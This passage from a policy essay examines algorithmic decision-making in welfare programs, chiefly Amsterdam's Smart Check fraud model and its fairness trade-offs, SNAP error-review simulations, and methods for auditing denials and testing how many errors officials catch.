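Amsterdam did much of this. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications for social assistance to send to its investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

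The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score, so officials could see why the model had flagged someone. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions on automation bias.

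The city then had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
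| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on foreigners by the first three measures and harsher on the Dutch by the last. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all these measures between two groups if one group's applications need investigating more often than the other's.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that the same share of applicants in each group would be investigated needlessly. But this can leave blameless foreigners more likely to be investigated than blameless Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applications in the data needed investigating, compared with 60 percent of the others, so a smaller share of the foreigners were blameless. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 28 percent chance of being investigated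 and a blameless foreigner 37 percent. The third measure, the false positive rate, is closer to what someone entitled to benefits would care about. But all four measures depend on past officials' opinions of which applications needed investigating, which the city admitted were subjective.

The city first tried the model on recent applications, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less if they had needed investigating and for more if they had not. The gap between nationalities almost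 disappeared. Rotterdam, by contrast, wrote a bias test for its welfare fraud model but never used it, according to Lighthouse Reports.

In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than foreigners, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

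The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, saying that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center says that a person assessed each application as well, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no direct comparison was possible. If so, neither side can show which method did better on the same applications.

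The bias result may also be partly due to chance. If the pilot had produced 80 false flags among equal numbers of men and women, a 22 percent gap would mean 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily be chance. With 400 false flags, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same percentage gap.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

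Stopping was reasonable because the model had not reduced the number of investigations, which was meant to be its justification. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. An agency that compares officials with software should decide beforehand what it will do if the officials fail.

### Using a model to choose what officials check

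Some American states want to use software to choose what staff review before a claim is paid. After a caseworker decides a SNAP claim, an experienced colleague checks it for mistakes. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing what the colleague should check. The first ranks whole cases using a risk model adapted from one by Eric Giannella of the Better Government Lab. The second uses a language model to read the file and point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. The third combines the two methods.

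The simulation covered 27 states (counting Washington, D.C.) with payment error rates of at least 6 percent, the level at which the 2025 law makes them share the cost of benefits. The combination brought 26 of them below 6 percent, compared with 25 for the risk model and 19 for the language model. Where both the risk model and the combination succeeded, the risk model typically required about seven times as much spending on reviews (2.5 to 14 times under other assumptions). The reviews generally cost far less than even the smallest charge the state would otherwise face.

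Chohlas-Wood took errors that auditors had already recorded and, without having a language model read any files, assumed that one would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the paperwork and that 80 percent of its flags would be right. The study also assumed that a reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80 percent of the real errors, so checking a flag would have a 64 percent chance of correcting something. An ordinary search of one part of a file was assumed to take ten minutes and succeed half the time when there was an error to find. These assumptions largely explain the savings. The public data also understates most states' error rates, which makes the target easier to reach.

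The simulation only partly measures harm to claimants. It counts underpayments as errors, and correcting those helps families. Correcting an overpayment early can also spare a family a later debt. But the data covers only eligible households that were already receiving benefits, so it leaves out anyone a state had wrongly refused. In the simulation, a false flag takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time and never leads her to cut a correct benefit, although the caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong suggestions. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the results do not show whether such tools would reduce wrongful denials, and wants trials to measure delays and paperwork too.

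A randomized trial due to end in March 2027 may provide some evidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (2026), led by a researcher at Yale, compares a predictive model with a rule that selects cases mostly by benefit amount. Michigan already uses an AI "case reader" that runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state says that all applications are subject to review, but it would have to audit its refusals to know whether the review protects applicants.

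### What should the official see, and when?

An agency can let software approve clear claims but not refuse any. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications, and the software approves 6,000 that would each have taken an official 20 minutes. That frees 2,000 hours, enough to spend an extra half hour on each of the other 4,000. Most claimants also get their money sooner. If 1 percent of the automatic approvals are wrong, the agency pays 60 people who are not entitled, and fraudsters may learn what the software approves. Sending a random sample of approvals to officials would limit both problems. The agency should write off overpayments that its own software caused, so that a quick approval does not later become a debt. The main danger is that officials come to treat any claim the software did not approve as suspicious.

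The official should also see the record behind each flag. If the screen in Telangana had shown the car owner's full name and address beside those of Bismillah Bee's husband, an official could have noticed the difference in seconds. This takes some design work and a little of each official's time. The claimant should see the record too, with any stranger's private details hidden, because she knows best whether it is hers, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out. A risk score has no such record behind it, even if officials can see what raised it, as they could in Amsterdam.

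An agency can also ask the official to record her own judgement before she sees the software's. She then can't simply adopt its answer, and the agency continually gets independent decisions to compare with the software's. But she has to read the whole file, which uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. The agency could do this with only one file in ten and send disagreements to a second official. For data matching, the official needs the vehicle record to judge whether a family owns a car, so the agency can show her the record and hide only the software's conclusion.

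There is little evidence that officials make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing the algorithm's score. Child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania succeeded in correcting scores, but this does not show that hiding the score would help other officials. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that existing research gives no concrete answer about which forms of oversight suit benefits programs. An agency that tries hiding the score until officials have made a first judgment should do so for a randomly chosen set of files, so that it can measure the effect.

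### Paying until the claimant has been heard

If an agency keeps paying claimants until it has heard their cases, the agency bears the cost of its own delays. In the earlier example, software correctly flagged 40,000 households and wrongly flagged 47,500. If each household receives $200 a month and a hearing takes two months to arrange, continuing to pay the ineligible households would cost $16 million, while stopping payments at once would withhold $19 million from eligible ones.

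With the more accurate software, which made only 2,100 false flags, stopping payments at once would withhold $840,000 from entitled families to save the same $16 million. That makes the financial case for stopping much stronger, although a missed month of food harms a family more than an extra payment harms the treasury. Stolen identities may justify an exception, because the payments go to the thief. An agency could hold those payments for a few days while it confirms the claimant's identity.

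Hearings also need staff. Missouri's agency estimated that it needed more than 400 people just to answer calls promptly, but it had between 200 and 300 for all the call centre's tasks. Daw and colleagues show that the standard staffing formula underestimates the staff needed, because it assumes that callers who hang up won't call back. People who need food do call back, so each abandoned call makes the queue longer. An agency that can't answer its phones should not treat a claimant's silence as a failure to respond.

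### Measuring how many errors officials catch

After launch, an agency can measure its officials' catch rate by giving them flags that it knows are false. It can take the files of people who investigators have confirmed are entitled to benefits and add an error, such as a stranger's car or a year's wages spread over the wrong months. To test a language model's summaries, it can remove an important fact from the summary and leave it in the file. Officials should know that test files exist but not which ones they are, and a supervisor must intercept the decisions before they affect anyone. The agency should mix in correct flags, or an official who rejects every flag will get a perfect score.

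The result will be uncertain, because a different set of test files would give a slightly different answer. The usual 95 percent margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share the agency finds and n is the number of cases. If officials catch 50 of 100 inserted errors, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. The true catch rate is therefore probably between 40 and 60 percent. The same formula works for audits of refusals.

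| What the agency tests | Cases | Result | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 100 | 50% caught | 40% to 60% |
| Inserted errors | 400 | 50% caught | 45% to 55% |
| Denials and closures | 250 | 5% wrong | 2.3% to 7.7% |
| Denials and closures | 1,000 | 5% wrong | 3.6% to 6.4% |

A test with 100 errors is enough to tell whether officials catch most of them or hardly any, but not to rank offices. If one office catches 50 and another catches 60, the difference could be chance. If only a few officials take the test, the difference could also come from one careless person missing ten errors.

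The test takes fairly little time. Officials can review a hundred false flags and a hundred correct ones in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. But the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to insert, and officials may be more careful if they suspect a test. When an error gets through, the agency should check which of the five conditions for overriding was missing, because more training won't help an official who had no time to open the file.

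### Auditing the people who were refused

The agency also needs to know how many entitled people it turns away, whether or not the software flagged them. It should draw a random sample from all denials, suspensions and closures, including those for a missed interview or document. Auditors who had no part in the decisions should contact the households and decide each case again. If the agency makes 100,000 such decisions a year and auditors find 5 percent of a sample of 1,000 wrong, it has probably wronged between 3,600 and 6,400 households. If each case takes three hours, the audit would keep nearly two people busy for a year.

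Some households will have moved or will not answer, and their absence can skew the result by far more than the margin of error. Suppose auditors reach 800 of the 1,000 and find that 40 were entitled, or 5 percent. If the other 200 were all entitled too, the true figure would be 24 percent. The agency should report how many households it could not reach, and spend money on finding them before enlarging the sample.

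### Who can stop the system?

Before an agency sees any audit results, it should publish which ones would make it stop using the software. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain bad results away. It also has to decide whether to keep the software when the results are inconclusive. Suppose it will tolerate wrongful decisions in at most 3 percent of denials and closures, and audits 1,000 of them. If it stops the software only when the whole likely range for the wrongful decision rate is above 3 percent, auditors must find at least 43 wrongful decisions. If it keeps the software only when the whole range is below 3 percent, 22 are enough to stop it. The second rule is stricter and will sometimes stop a good system by chance, but the first leaves claimants to bear the risk. An agency could use the stricter rule during a pilot, when stopping causes little disruption.

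The person who can stop the system should not be someone whose performance depends on its savings, as was the case for Robodebt's managers. In Amsterdam an elected politician stopped the model, although the people it would have affected had objected much earlier. The city consulted its Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates, which in March 2022 called for an end to the experiment. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some characteristics from the model, including age, but went ahead with the experiment.

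Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's guide, co-published by the American nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), would give such a group more power. Under its proposal, claimants, frontline staff and developers would take part from the first discussion of the problem until the agency retires the software. Claimants would be paid for their work and have formal powers, at least to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. This goes further than Green's institutional oversight, which focuses on evidence and public approval before launch. The guide's approach would take longer and cost more, and 15 volunteers can't represent every claimant. If Amsterdam's council had been able to veto the model, the city would have saved money but might never have tested its caseworkers for bias.

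Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want someone to watch the whole system. If officials suddenly override the software less often, senior staff should find out why. If the software regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little care, senior staff should correct it instead of expecting frontline officials to fix every case.

An agency that has laid off the officials its software replaced can't switch the software off without making claimants wait. The CDT guide therefore advises agencies to keep enough staff to retire a system, and to consider approving claims by default when they can't review them in time. Default approval would pay some people who aren't entitled to benefits, so an agency would need to limit how long it lasts.
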